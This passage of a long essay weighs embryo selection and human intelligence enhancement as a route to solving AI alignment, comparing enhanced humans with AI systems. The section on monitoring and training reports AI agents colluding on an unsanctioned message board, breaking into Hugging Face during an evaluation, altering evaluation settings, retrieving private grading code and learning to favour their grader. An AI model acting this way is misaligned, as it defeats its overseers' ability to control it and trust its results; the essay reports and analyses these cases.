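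The size of the drop is disputed. One commercial score correlates 0.41 with a short reasoning test among British adults, and 0.36 between siblings in 4,642 pairs. Squaring the sibling figure shows that the score explains about 13% of the variance, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain 5.8 points. The score's developers argue that the true benefit is larger, because a test that takes a few minutes measures ability imprecisely. Correcting for this raises the sibling correlation to 0.46 and the gain to 7.4 points. The correction is standard, but outsiders cannot reproduce the score because the company keeps its method of calculating it secret.

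The geneticist Sasha Gusev is more sceptical in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Based on a large study of siblings, he assumes that scores built from common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in test scores within families. Choosing the best of ten embryos would then add about 6 points, and he notes that one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. The 14% limit was also measured with imperfect tests, so correcting for noise would raise it. Both sides therefore estimate a gain of about 6 to 7 points from ten embryos, and disagree mainly about whether that is a lot. Rare variants, which these scores largely miss, could eventually increase the gain.

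### What companies sell

In June 2025 the New York company Nucleus Genomics began offering a $5,999 service that ranks embryos on intelligence and many other traits, according to *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, a critical article in Scientific American. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that a competitor, Herasight, followed with an IQ predictor and estimated that using it to choose an embryo would add 6 to 9 points. By October 2025 Nucleus was also selling a full IVF package from $30,000, according to Axios' *Startup to use AI to assess disease risk in embryos* (2025).

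In autumn 2026 Nucleus announced a new model that it said could find a 14-point IQ gap between embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives the projection as 14.3 points among ten embryos. The figure compares the best embryo with the worst, which few parents would have chosen. Compared with an average embryo, the gain is about 7 points, and the formula gives that result only if the score explains 19% of the variance in IQ between people. Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, cites an outside analysis that puts the gain closer to 5 points. Komando also reports that in September the advertising industry's watchdog told Nucleus to change advertisements suggesting that it can accurately identify the embryo with the highest IQ.

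Parents may not use the scores as the advertisements suggest. In the interview *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight discusses why most parents do not simply choose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ.

### The law, editing and eggs from other cells

No federal law in the United States forbids ranking embryos by predicted IQ. Nucleus's laboratory follows the same rules as other clinical genetic testing, but these mainly cover how accurately a laboratory reads DNA, not whether its predictions about a child come true. In 2026 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advised clinics not to offer polygenic testing of embryos yet, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* lists similar warnings from other professional societies. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions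 that the regulator has approved, which rules out choosing by IQ.

The law treats editing embryos much more severely than choosing them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, using CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. Since 2015 the US Congress has used budget laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

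Editing for intelligence also requires knowing which genetic variants affect the brain, and researchers mostly do not know this. Selection can work without that knowledge because parents pass on long stretches of DNA together, so a score can use variants that sit near the ones that have an effect. Each variant that affects intelligence has a tiny effect, so a large gain would require hundreds of accurate edits, and every cut may damage DNA somewhere else.

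Iterated selection avoids most of the editing but needs eggs and sperm made from other cells. The main obstacle is what *Methods for strong human germline engineering* calls epigenomic correctness. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that help control which genes are active, and eggs and sperm need a particular pattern of these marks. An embryo with exactly the intended DNA sequence could still develop abnormally if the marks were wrong. Karavani and colleagues judged in 2019 that eggs and sperm made from other cells were not close to use in human reproduction. Progress on this problem is the main development to watch, because a solution for infertile couples would also supply what iterated selection lacks.

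### What selection may change by accident

Most variants that affect intelligence also affect other traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Parents who select for one trait therefore shift others too. For example, Soviet geneticists who bred foxes only for tameness also got foxes with floppy ears and patchy coats. Karavani and colleagues warned that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia.

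Later data are more reassuring about autism. Among more than 5,000 American children aged nine and ten, those with higher scores on the commercial predictor described above had slightly fewer autistic traits, and fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder. But the data compare children from different families, so richer homes may explain part of the pattern. The children were also too young for the data to show much about anorexia, which usually begins in adolescence.

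When British siblings differ by one standard deviation in the score, the higher-scoring sibling is on average 0.05 standard deviations lower in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, and slightly more satisfied with their friendships. Picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations, so its effect on temperament would be too small to notice in a single child.

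If a large programme of iterated selection raised the score by ten standard deviations and every relation stayed linear, IQ would rise by about 53 points. Neuroticism would also fall by half a standard deviation, though nobody would have chosen that change. People with unusually little anxiety might be pleasant company, or they might worry too little about the harm they could do. None of these measures captures concern for other people, so a change in it could go unnoticed, and we can't tell from these scores whether people enhanced this far would be benevolent.

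There is also little reason to trust a linear extrapolation that far. Karavani and colleagues mention an exceptionally tall professional basketball player whose score for height was more than four standard deviations above average. A score ten standard deviations above average would be far outside anything researchers have observed. Researchers estimate each variant's effect in people whose other variants are mostly ordinary, and thousands of rarely combined variants might interact in ways that do not appear in such people. Brains might also need a balance between traits, which selection in one direction could upset. Scores also lose accuracy in populations unlike the one that supplied the data, and a laboratory-bred lineage would be such a population.

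Gusev gives another reason for caution. Genes can influence a child directly, when the child inherits them, and indirectly, when they affect how the parents raise the child. One analysis of British data found a correlation of −0.59 between the two kinds of effect on cognitive ability. Taken literally, this would mean that genes that raise a person's IQ tend to lower their children's IQ through upbringing. Gusev thinks it more likely that the studies contain biases that nobody yet understands, which would then also be present in the scores.

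### A child who cannot consent

No child consents to its genes, but usually nobody chooses those genes either. Selecting among embryos changes this situation fairly little. The parents could have had the same child by ordinary conception, and if they had chosen another embryo, that child would not have existed. The child therefore can't easily complain that selection made it worse off, unless its life is very bad.

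Editing is more like treating a patient who cannot be asked for consent. The same embryo would probably have become a child anyway, so an edit that goes wrong leaves that child worse off. Iterated selection fits neither description. The child could not have existed without the laboratory, but its genome would also be unlike any that natural conception is likely to produce, so the reassurance that it is an ordinary sibling no longer applies. In all three cases, other people make the choice expecting the child to be grateful, and the child's genes help form the character that will affect whether it is.

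### Why slowness allows correction

Parents who choose an embryo today will not know for about twenty years what kind of adult they have chosen, and testing the child early is only a limited guide. *The link between genes and kids' IQ shifts as they grow up* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that followed thousands of British children from age 4 to 16. The link between IQ and common variants associated with education grew stronger with age, while the link between rare damaging variants and lower IQ grew weaker. A test at age four could therefore underestimate both the benefits and the side effects of selecting for common variants.

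But the delay gives researchers time to notice harmful side effects. Unlike the machines in Good's intelligence explosion, people chosen as embryos need two or three decades to produce the next generation, and with current scores each generation adds perhaps 5 IQ points. In the meantime, researchers can compare the selected children with their siblings. If the selected children turn out colder or more anxious than expected, researchers can change the score, and later parents can stop using it.

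This protection is limited because children born before an error is corrected keep their genes and may pass them on. Companies also sell predictions before the results are known. Nucleus began selling IQ predictions for embryos in 2025, and by the time the first of those children turn twenty, parents will have relied on similar scores for two decades. An error common to these scores would affect many people before anyone detected it. Registers that follow these children into adulthood, with their consent once they can give it, would be a cheap way to detect such errors sooner.

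Iterated selection would remove most of the delay. Ten generations would take about five years in the laboratory, compared with about 250 years naturally. Ten natural generations give nine opportunities to observe the adults before continuing, but the intermediate laboratory embryos would never grow up. Any change in temperament would therefore build up through all ten cycles before anyone could observe it in a person. A cautious programme would stop after one or two cycles and wait for those children to become adults, but it would then be hardly faster than ordinary selection.

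## The proposal to make people smarter before building superintelligent AI

A delay of twenty years per generation matters much less if nobody is racing to build superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to shut down work on ever more capable AI, which they expect to kill everyone. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes using the extra time to make people smarter, so that they could work out how to align a superintelligent machine before anybody builds one.

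Yudkowsky and Soares think the alignment problem has a solution, but they don't think people are clever enough to find it or to tell whether they have found it. They compare present researchers to alchemists, who were sure they were close to making gold. Scientists usually discover such mistakes when an experiment fails, but a failed experiment with a superintelligence might leave no chance to run another. They cite Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data, as evidence that people can sometimes find the right answer without failing first. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might notice when they were rationalising, and might stop expecting success from ideas that won't work.

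Many AI researchers hope to hand the problem to AI systems instead. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system able to solve it would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They consider humans "pre-aligned", because the smartest people alive have the same basic social motives as everyone else, and a modestly enhanced person would keep a normal human brain structure and emotions. The proposal uses enhanced people as a step towards machine superintelligence. They would only have to design a machine that stays aligned as it grows, without having to stay sane while their own minds grew millions of times larger.

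If Anyone Builds It accepts that such a team could still go wrong, as any group with great responsibility can. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the problem to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares still think it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

The condition about altruism is hard to apply to genetic methods because an embryo, unlike an adult volunteer, has no record of kindness to check. If enhancement happens before birth, the institution can check character only when it decides which enhanced adults to hire, and it has no control over the ones it turns away.

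### A wider case for more intelligence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives more general reasons in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). One uses the reversal test from Bostrom's work on enhancement. Hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would lower the risk of extinction from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest. So raising it would probably lower the risk.

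Benson-Tilsen doesn't regard this as a proof, and gives a good answer to it in the sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*. Laws and customs have adapted to people's current abilities, and a rapid change in ability could upset them. The present level would then be special for a reason, not by coincidence. This answer is weaker for slow change, which gives institutions time to adapt again.

Another reason is that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones. It takes more knowledge to perform surgery than to cut a patient open, and it is harder to get useful power from nuclear material than to make it melt down. Someone who only wants to build a powerful AI can try again after each failure, while someone who wants a safe one may get only one attempt and has to rely on foresight. Benson-Tilsen concludes that extra intelligence helps careful people more than careless ones. This seems right for a problem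 that thinking can solve, though a technology can do harm long before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Benson-Tilsen also wants enhancement to be widely available. Societies normally rely on a large majority to restrain the few who behave badly. A technology that strengthens only a few people weakens that restraint, while one that strengthens nearly everyone should preserve it. He therefore rules out restricting enhancement to good people as a safeguard, which he considers mostly infeasible and ethically fraught. His plan relies on the balance among millions of unselected people, whereas the plan in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement relies on the character of a chosen team.

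### Whether people are harder to align than machines

In a November 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. He points out that humans already show the failures people fear in AI. Humans have selfish drives for power, pleasure and status, clever sociopaths plan betrayals and coups, and people tend to become worse when they hold wealth or power for a long time. He then draws six contrasts between an AI system and an enhanced person.

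| | AI system | Enhanced person |
|---|---|---|
| Known algorithms | Developers know its learning method, its data and its rewards | Nobody knows how brains learn values, or in any detail how genes shape character |
| Readable thoughts | Monitors can read its reasoning and internal signals without its noticing | Brain scanners recover very little, and the person knows they are there |
| Controlled training | Developers can choose nearly everything it learns from | Children find their own information and often reject what adults teach |
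| Pausing and copying | Developers can stop it, restore an earlier version or test many copies | Nobody can do any of this to a brain |
| Direct editing | Developers can adjust internal features or train a behaviour away | Stimulating the brain's reward system would be far cruder |
| Variation | One good system can be copied exactly | Each person needs aligning separately |

These differences are real, but they favour AI only to the extent that they help developers produce systems with good values. The evidence from 2026 on whether they do is mixed.

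People can know a learning algorithm without knowing what it will produce. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful behaviour. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Nobody has a comparable theory of how children acquire motives, so Millidge is right about the comparison. But the theory for machines is new, and its prediction about varied training is worrying.

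Control over training has a similar limit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. That run had no safety training, so the result shows what happens when nobody counteracts the tendency. Still, the developers chose all of the model's training, and it learned something they hadn't intended. Millidge says the same happens with children.

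Monitoring has been more useful for explaining misbehaviour than for preventing it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. These findings came after the break-in, though no brain scanner could reveal as much about 700 human conspirators.

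The ability to pause an AI and restore an earlier version is probably the strongest of the six advantages, since nobody can restore a person's earlier character. But it helps only if someone notices the fault. Millidge grants that a developer who retrains a model until it looks safe may end up with one that fools the detector. Agents can also tamper with the tests. OpenAI reported, in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that five agents had run commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

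Retraining a model's character sometimes works quite well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Developers have more access to a model's mind than a surgeon has to a person's, but this does not yet give them dependable control.

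Variation among enhanced people could make them more or less safe than copies of one AI. Suppose each of 1,000 enhanced people independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous. About ten of them will be, and the chance that none is dangerous is about 1 in 23,000. If one AI model has the same 1% risk and its owner makes 1,000 copies, there is a 99% chance that no copy is dangerous and a 1% chance that all of them are. The human case is worse if ten people can do irreparable harm, and better if the other 990 can stop them. A commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* is hopeful that the others could stop them, and would accept 1% psychopaths but not 10%. The risks would not be fully independent if a clinic used the same faulty score to choose all 1,000 embryos.

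Copying a good model doesn't guarantee that the copies will behave well together, either. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents can act less safely than one agent, largely because each agent leaves the checking to the others.

Millidge concludes that if people can't align AI systems that they understand completely and can edit at will, they have no hope of aligning enhanced humans. He overstates how well anyone understands these systems. His conclusion also follows only if AI systems and enhanced humans start equally far from good values, which his critics deny.

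### What "pre-aligned" can mean

Kaarel Hänni makes this objection in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. He assumes that a being's values depend fairly smoothly on what it is made of and how it grows up. People who grow up in present societies mostly have decent values, so slightly modified people in slightly modified societies should too. In his archery analogy, people drew the target of good values around where the human arrow had landed, so the sensible way to hit it again is to shoot a similar arrow in a similar way.

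If Hänni is right, it matters less that we don't know how brains produce kindness, because nobody has to build it from nothing. The argument is weakest in its use of the word "smoothly", since a small genetic change could have a large effect on motives, and a large change in intelligence is not a small change anyway. A commenter proposes looking at puberty, when what people want changes a lot, to see whether the changes are stranger in more intelligent children. This test would be cheap, and studying twins could help separate the causes.

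Not every person is "pre-aligned". Humans have carried out massacres and run slave economies, and most of those who took part had ordinary brains. Hänni makes the weaker claim that most people think it very bad to kill or rob others and would not kill in normal circumstances. Those circumstances include police, neighbours and opponents of about the same strength. Enhancement could remove that equality of strength, and Fox and Shulman argued that cooperation which rests on it may not outlast it. "Pre-aligned" is therefore best understood to mean that a typical person raised in ordinary conditions will probably care about others to some extent. Nobody can say nearly as much in advance about a new kind of mind, but this doesn't guarantee that people with unusual power will care about others.

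Millidge denies that humans have special access to good values. He thinks the morals we most want to pass on come from culture and language, and often oppose our innate desires, so language models learn them too. The models do have a strong grasp of contemporary morality, but knowing what is right doesn't guarantee acting on it. A con artist knows what honesty requires, and Millidge's own examples of human misconduct involve people who knew the rules.

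His point about history is harder to answer. Most earlier societies would see present values as a disaster, so we have no record of human values staying fixed through great change. Someone who calls these changes progress, and would say the same of changes in enhanced people's values, has no clear reason not to say it of AI's values too. Hänni replies by separating the changes people would endorse after careful reflection from those that merely happen to them. The distinction is sound, but nobody has a test for it that outsiders could apply to a person much cleverer than they are.

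Some of Hänni's other points have little to do with benevolence. He writes that it would be very bad if enhanced people made the rest of the world unliveable and killed everyone else, but that the future would still be human, which he considers important.

A more cautious version of the proposal would choose its subjects by their conduct. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about brain implants, suggests picking adults who have long careers of helping others and whose friends speak well of them, and enhancing several together so that no one person's quirks dominate. Its author expects people who are good at observing their own minds to keep their values more stable. A commenter objects that kindness may not be enough, because a kind mind could come to prefer new, happier beings to the people who already exist. The commenter would look for people who had kept promises that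 required sacrifice when they expected no reward.

### Intelligence and kindness in ordinary people

It would help to know whether smarter people already behave better or worse. *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 studies covering 162,636 participants. It reports correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People |
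|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.00 | 109,984 |
| Honesty–humility | 0.02 | 32,165 |
| Compassion, Big Five Aspect Scales | 0.10 | 3,044 |
| Compassion, Big Five Inventory–2 | 0.01 | 1,477 |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 28,635 |

These effects are tiny. If they stayed linear, someone 50 IQ points above another person would on average be a third of a standard deviation more compassionate by the most favourable figure, or a quarter of a standard deviation less altruistic by the least favourable one. Participants rated themselves. The data also compare different people, so they can't show how raising one person's intelligence would affect these traits. *How Personality Traits Relate to Cognitive Abilities* reports similarly mixed results, in which compassion generally rises with ability and politeness generally falls.

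Research on whether intelligence is linked to manipulativeness and callousness is also inconclusive. *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress* describes one meta-analysis that found no link between intelligence and the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). A later meta-analysis linked Machiavellianism with reasoning ability. Other studies found less psychopathy among more intelligent people.

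Violent crime is much more strongly related to intelligence. The Swedish study *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* included 119,195 pairs of full brothers, of whom 6.6% had been convicted of a violent crime. The convicted men scored 0.72 standard deviations lower on cognitive ability than the others. Among half-brothers, the difference was 0.58 or 0.59. But convictions are a poor measure of the harm that matters here, because they miss offenders who were never caught, and a leader who starts a war usually commits no assault in person.

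Intelligence also helps people to cooperate when they meet repeatedly. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better if neither cheats. Cooperation began at similar rates in more and less intelligent groups, then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. Their later paper, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), again found that intelligence had a large long-run effect on cooperation. According to a review in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, cooperation is 5–8% higher at American colleges for every 100 points that their average score on the SAT admissions test is higher.

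Players in such games have a selfish reason to cooperate, because the partner can retaliate in the next round. The benefit shrinks when the partners are unequal and know it. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. The more intelligent players trusted weaker partners less. They also tried to force their preferred outcome in a game where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. This is probably the most relevant experiment for a society in which everyone knows who is enhanced, even though its players differed only within the normal range of intelligence.

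Exceptional altruism seems to have more than one source. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists, who try to give where money does most good, with 65 people who had donated organs to strangers and 176 ordinary people. The effective altruists gave away 15.6% of their income on average, the organ donors 10.5% and the ordinary people 3.7%. The effective altruists tended to reason better and the organ donors to have more empathy, and each ability independently predicted impartial, effective giving. Better reasoning might therefore make an already generous person more useful to strangers, but the study does not show whether it would make an indifferent person generous.

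These results suggest that modestly enhanced people would be about as kind as the rest of us. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which requires only that enhancement not make people worse. But the results give no reason to expect enhanced people to have better character overall, and the bad ones would be more capable.

### A few geniuses or ten million

The two sides often have different degrees of enhancement in mind. *If Anyone Builds It* describes researchers slightly smarter than Einstein. Benson-Tilsen considers gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. Millidge imagines scores of 300 or more, over 13 standard deviations above the mean. If IQ followed a perfect bell curve, the smartest of eight billion people would score about 195.

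We can infer almost nothing from the personality data that far out. A correlation of 0.10 extended over 200 IQ points would make people 1.3 standard deviations more compassionate, while the figure for altruism would make them 0.9 standard deviations less altruistic. These large and opposite effects come from extending tiny ones on the unsupported assumption that the relationships stay linear. It is therefore reasonable for Yudkowsky and Soares to claim that modestly enhanced people would be familiar, and for Millidge to claim that extremely enhanced people would not.

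Millidge also imagines far more enhanced children. He guesses that each would cost $100,000, and calculates that a trillion dollars, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for ten million births a year. He argues that millions of people at the level of the greatest known geniuses would transform the world nearly as much as an AI explosion would, so limiting the children's IQ would not remove his worry.

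A modest programme also might not stay modest. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen says that enhanced people might develop the next generation of enhancement methods. This is self-enhancement in the usual sense, starting with humans. Hänni expects biology to slow it, because brains can't grow much and the present gene pool has a limited number of useful variants. A programme could also deliberately stop after one step, but its most capable members would then have to accept a limit set by others.

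### Who would hold the power

Even well-meaning enhanced people might gain more power than others can check. Benson-Tilsen discusses this risk in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which he wrote to look for reasons against his own work. An early cohort might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and seldom correct each other. The public might trust them too much, and ordinary institutions would find it harder to notice when they were lying, or to punish them. Benson-Tilsen compares intelligence without wisdom to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

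Hänni thinks power would still be less concentrated than with AI. Enhanced people would grow up in different families and countries, and no company would own them. They would cost about as much to raise and feed as anyone else, so ordinary workers would probably keep their jobs for longer. They would need the same air and food as everyone else, and the laws that protected their parents from fraud would protect other people too. These points are strong for a few thousand people born to willing parents, but they apply less well to children whom a government or company commissions in artificial wombs, which is closer to what Millidge describes.

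Wide access would make a small elite less likely. In the discussion below Hänni's article, Benson-Tilsen estimates that strong genetic enhancement could cost $5,000 to $25,000 per embryo, and suggests public vouchers that don't reward any particular choice of genes. He also expects a continuous range of abilities, because parents would want different things and genes only partly determine intelligence. A critic of his *New cause area* (2026) answers that inventors don't decide how societies use a technology. If Bulgaria adopted enhancement and Romania banned it, the critic expects Bulgarians to treat Romanians as inferiors, as groups that thought themselves genetically superior have treated others before.

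Offering enhancement to everyone and limiting it to trustworthy people can both be unsafe. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Biological superintelligence*, a commenter compares general access to handing out nuclear weapons, since a few users could do enormous damage. The commenter considers it reasonable to enhance only trustworthy people, but warns that the upgrade might change a person more than any psychedelic drug. In that case, someone's past good character would be poor evidence of how they would behave afterwards. Wide access is safer if defence is easier than attack. If attack is easier, a small team is safer, provided its values survive the enhancement. The post doesn't address this choice and claims that human-like superintelligence solves alignment by avoiding it.

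### Whether smarter people would hasten dangerous AI

More intelligent people might build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons to expect this. Work on AI capabilities pays well, suits people who like technical puzzles and gives quick feedback, and many people can do it at once. He thinks progress on alignment comes more from understanding one constraint after another, and needs patience and humility as well as a high IQ. Regulation depends on persuasion and negotiation, which clever ideas do less to speed up.

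Enhancement could do harm even if it sped up alignment and capabilities research equally. Suppose alignment needs 60 more years of work at the present rate and dangerous AI needs 40. If enhanced people double the speed of both, alignment takes 30 years and dangerous AI takes 20. Dangerous AI still arrives first, and it arrives 20 years sooner. In this example, the plan works only if the speed-up factor for alignment is more than 1.5 times the factor for capabilities, or if something else holds capabilities research back.

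Benson-Tilsen expects smarter researchers to see the danger more clearly, just as people comfortable with exponential growth worry early in an epidemic. They would also make it harder for others to dismiss warnings as ignorance. If enhancement brought cures and new technology, people would have less reason to gamble on AI to get them. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* objects that millions of living people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI, which suggests that strategic judgement doesn't rise much with intelligence. Many of those people may disagree about the danger or may never have studied it, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. But it still counts against expecting enhanced people to choose alignment research unprompted.

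Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of this problem by insisting that AI development stop first. They say enhanced researchers would probably need years or decades and could not win a race against the AI industry. Their proposal therefore requires a shutdown, which would be difficult to enforce. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

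### Whether there is time

Millidge estimates that large-scale enhancement would take at least 40 to 50 years in total: 15 to 30 to develop the technology, at least 20 more for the children to grow up, and more time for them to solve anything. Scientists have made eggs and sperm from other cells in mice but not yet in humans, and as far as he knows, no artificial womb has carried any animal from fertilisation to birth. A smaller programme that used ordinary pregnancies would not need artificial wombs. Benson-Tilsen thinks that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years, after which the children would still have to grow up.

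He concedes in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* that genetic enhancement is nearly useless if AI that can take over the world arrives within 15 years. But he argues that hurrying it is worthwhile even for people who expect such AI soon. Let h be the chance each year that it arrives, given that it hasn't yet. If enhanced people would make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of survival rises by

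(1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

The rows for 10% and 5% use his assumptions, and the row for 2% shows what a partly effective ban might do.

| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Chance of reaching year 40 | Chance of reaching year 50 | Gain from the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 points |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 points |

Even one percentage point is valuable when everyone's life is at stake. But the formula assumes that enhanced people would certainly succeed as soon as they were ready, so the true gain is smaller. The table also shows how much the plan depends on slowing AI. Cutting the yearly risk from 5% to 2% raises the chance of reaching year 40 by 32 points, several times the gain from speeding up enhancement by any ten years. Benson-Tilsen would agree that a halt comes first, but he asks what people would do with it, because a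 pause only postpones the danger unless it produces a lasting solution.

Enhancing adults would avoid the twenty-year wait for children to grow up, and he says he would probably switch to it if there were a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he doubts it would be faster. Researchers can learn which genes matter by studying living people, but they have no such data on treatments for adult brains. Each trial might take months or years, and adult brains have lost much of the flexibility of childhood.

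Millidge sees one benefit in the long wait. The first enhanced children would give 10 to 20 years' warning, during which neuroscience might improve enough to monitor and correct them. But scientists who understood brains that well could probably also run a brain as software, or copy its algorithms into a machine. He therefore thinks enhanced humans are unlikely to become the first superintelligence.

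## Attempts to improve moral motives by biological means

Enhancing only people who are already altruistic leaves two problems. Their motives may change as their abilities grow, and other people may get the same technology without anyone checking their character. Some philosophers therefore want to improve people's motives directly, which is called moral enhancement. Moral bioenhancement does this with drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods, alongside upbringing and education.

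In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that the world urgently needs moral bioenhancement because cognitive enhancement is dangerous without it. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010) quotes their argument as five claims. Causing great harm is much easier than doing equally great good. Scientific progress puts the means of mass killing within reach of ever smaller groups, and cognitive enhancement would speed it up. Among billions of people, a few are bound to want to use those means. Moral enhancement strong enough to prevent this is not yet possible. Until it is, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the damage.

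Some invented figures show how the danger grows. Suppose N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a one in a hundred million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 0.00000001)ᴺ

| People with the means | Chance of catastrophe in a year | Chance within twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3 million | 3.0% | 45% |
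| 10 million | 9.5% | 86% |

The people in the bottom row are no worse than those in the top row. The middle row approximates what embryo selection might do if using a dangerous technology required an IQ of about 145, since an average gain of 5 points would nearly triple the number of people above that level.

To bring ten million people back to a yearly risk of 1%, a treatment would have to cut each person's chance tenfold, or work perfectly on nine people in ten. Treating nine in ten would be enough only if the untreated tenth were typical, but people who want to do harm are probably more likely to refuse. This helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wrote that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever becomes safe and effective.

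### Whether harm is easier than help

Harris calls the first claim absurd. He gives the example of a passenger on a 2009 flight to Detroit who overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board within moments. He also notes that vaccines save millions. Persson and Savulescu (2011) reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few will ever have the chance to save as many, because a rescuer needs a threat that already exists. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place, so removing one can bring it down.

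Persson and Savulescu seem right about deliberate acts, but Harris's objection about carelessness is better. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots, and kindness does not prevent accidents. Persson and Savulescu accept this, but say they claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary, not that it is enough. This concession weakens their case. If half of each person's chance of causing a catastrophe came from accidents, a perfect moral treatment for all ten million people would lower the yearly risk only from 9.5% to 4.9%.

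### Which enhancement has to come first

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the ethicist Elizabeth Fenton points out that biological moral enhancement will need much better science than we have, and that cognitively enhanced scientists would probably produce that science sooner. Slowing cognitive enhancement would therefore delay moral enhancement too.

Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small gain, because life is already good. Fenton replies that life is not so good for people who struggle with disease or crop failure, and that clever enough scientists might prevent other disasters, such as severe climate change.

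Persson and Savulescu agree that moral enhancement depends on scientific progress. They say they never asked anyone to halt cognitive enhancement, and ask why society can't pursue both, with some of the faster research going into moral enhancement. But they admit that the search for a treatment may take "quite possibly too much time". On the invented figures, if ten million people had the means to cause a catastrophe for twenty years before a treatment arrived, one would probably happen in that time.

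One way to shorten the wait would be to enhance only a small group of researchers. A thousand extra people would add almost nothing to the risk in the table, but their discoveries might add a great deal if they made dangerous technology easier for everyone else to use. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that the original proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement, so the order of research remains a weak point.

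### The freedom to do wrong

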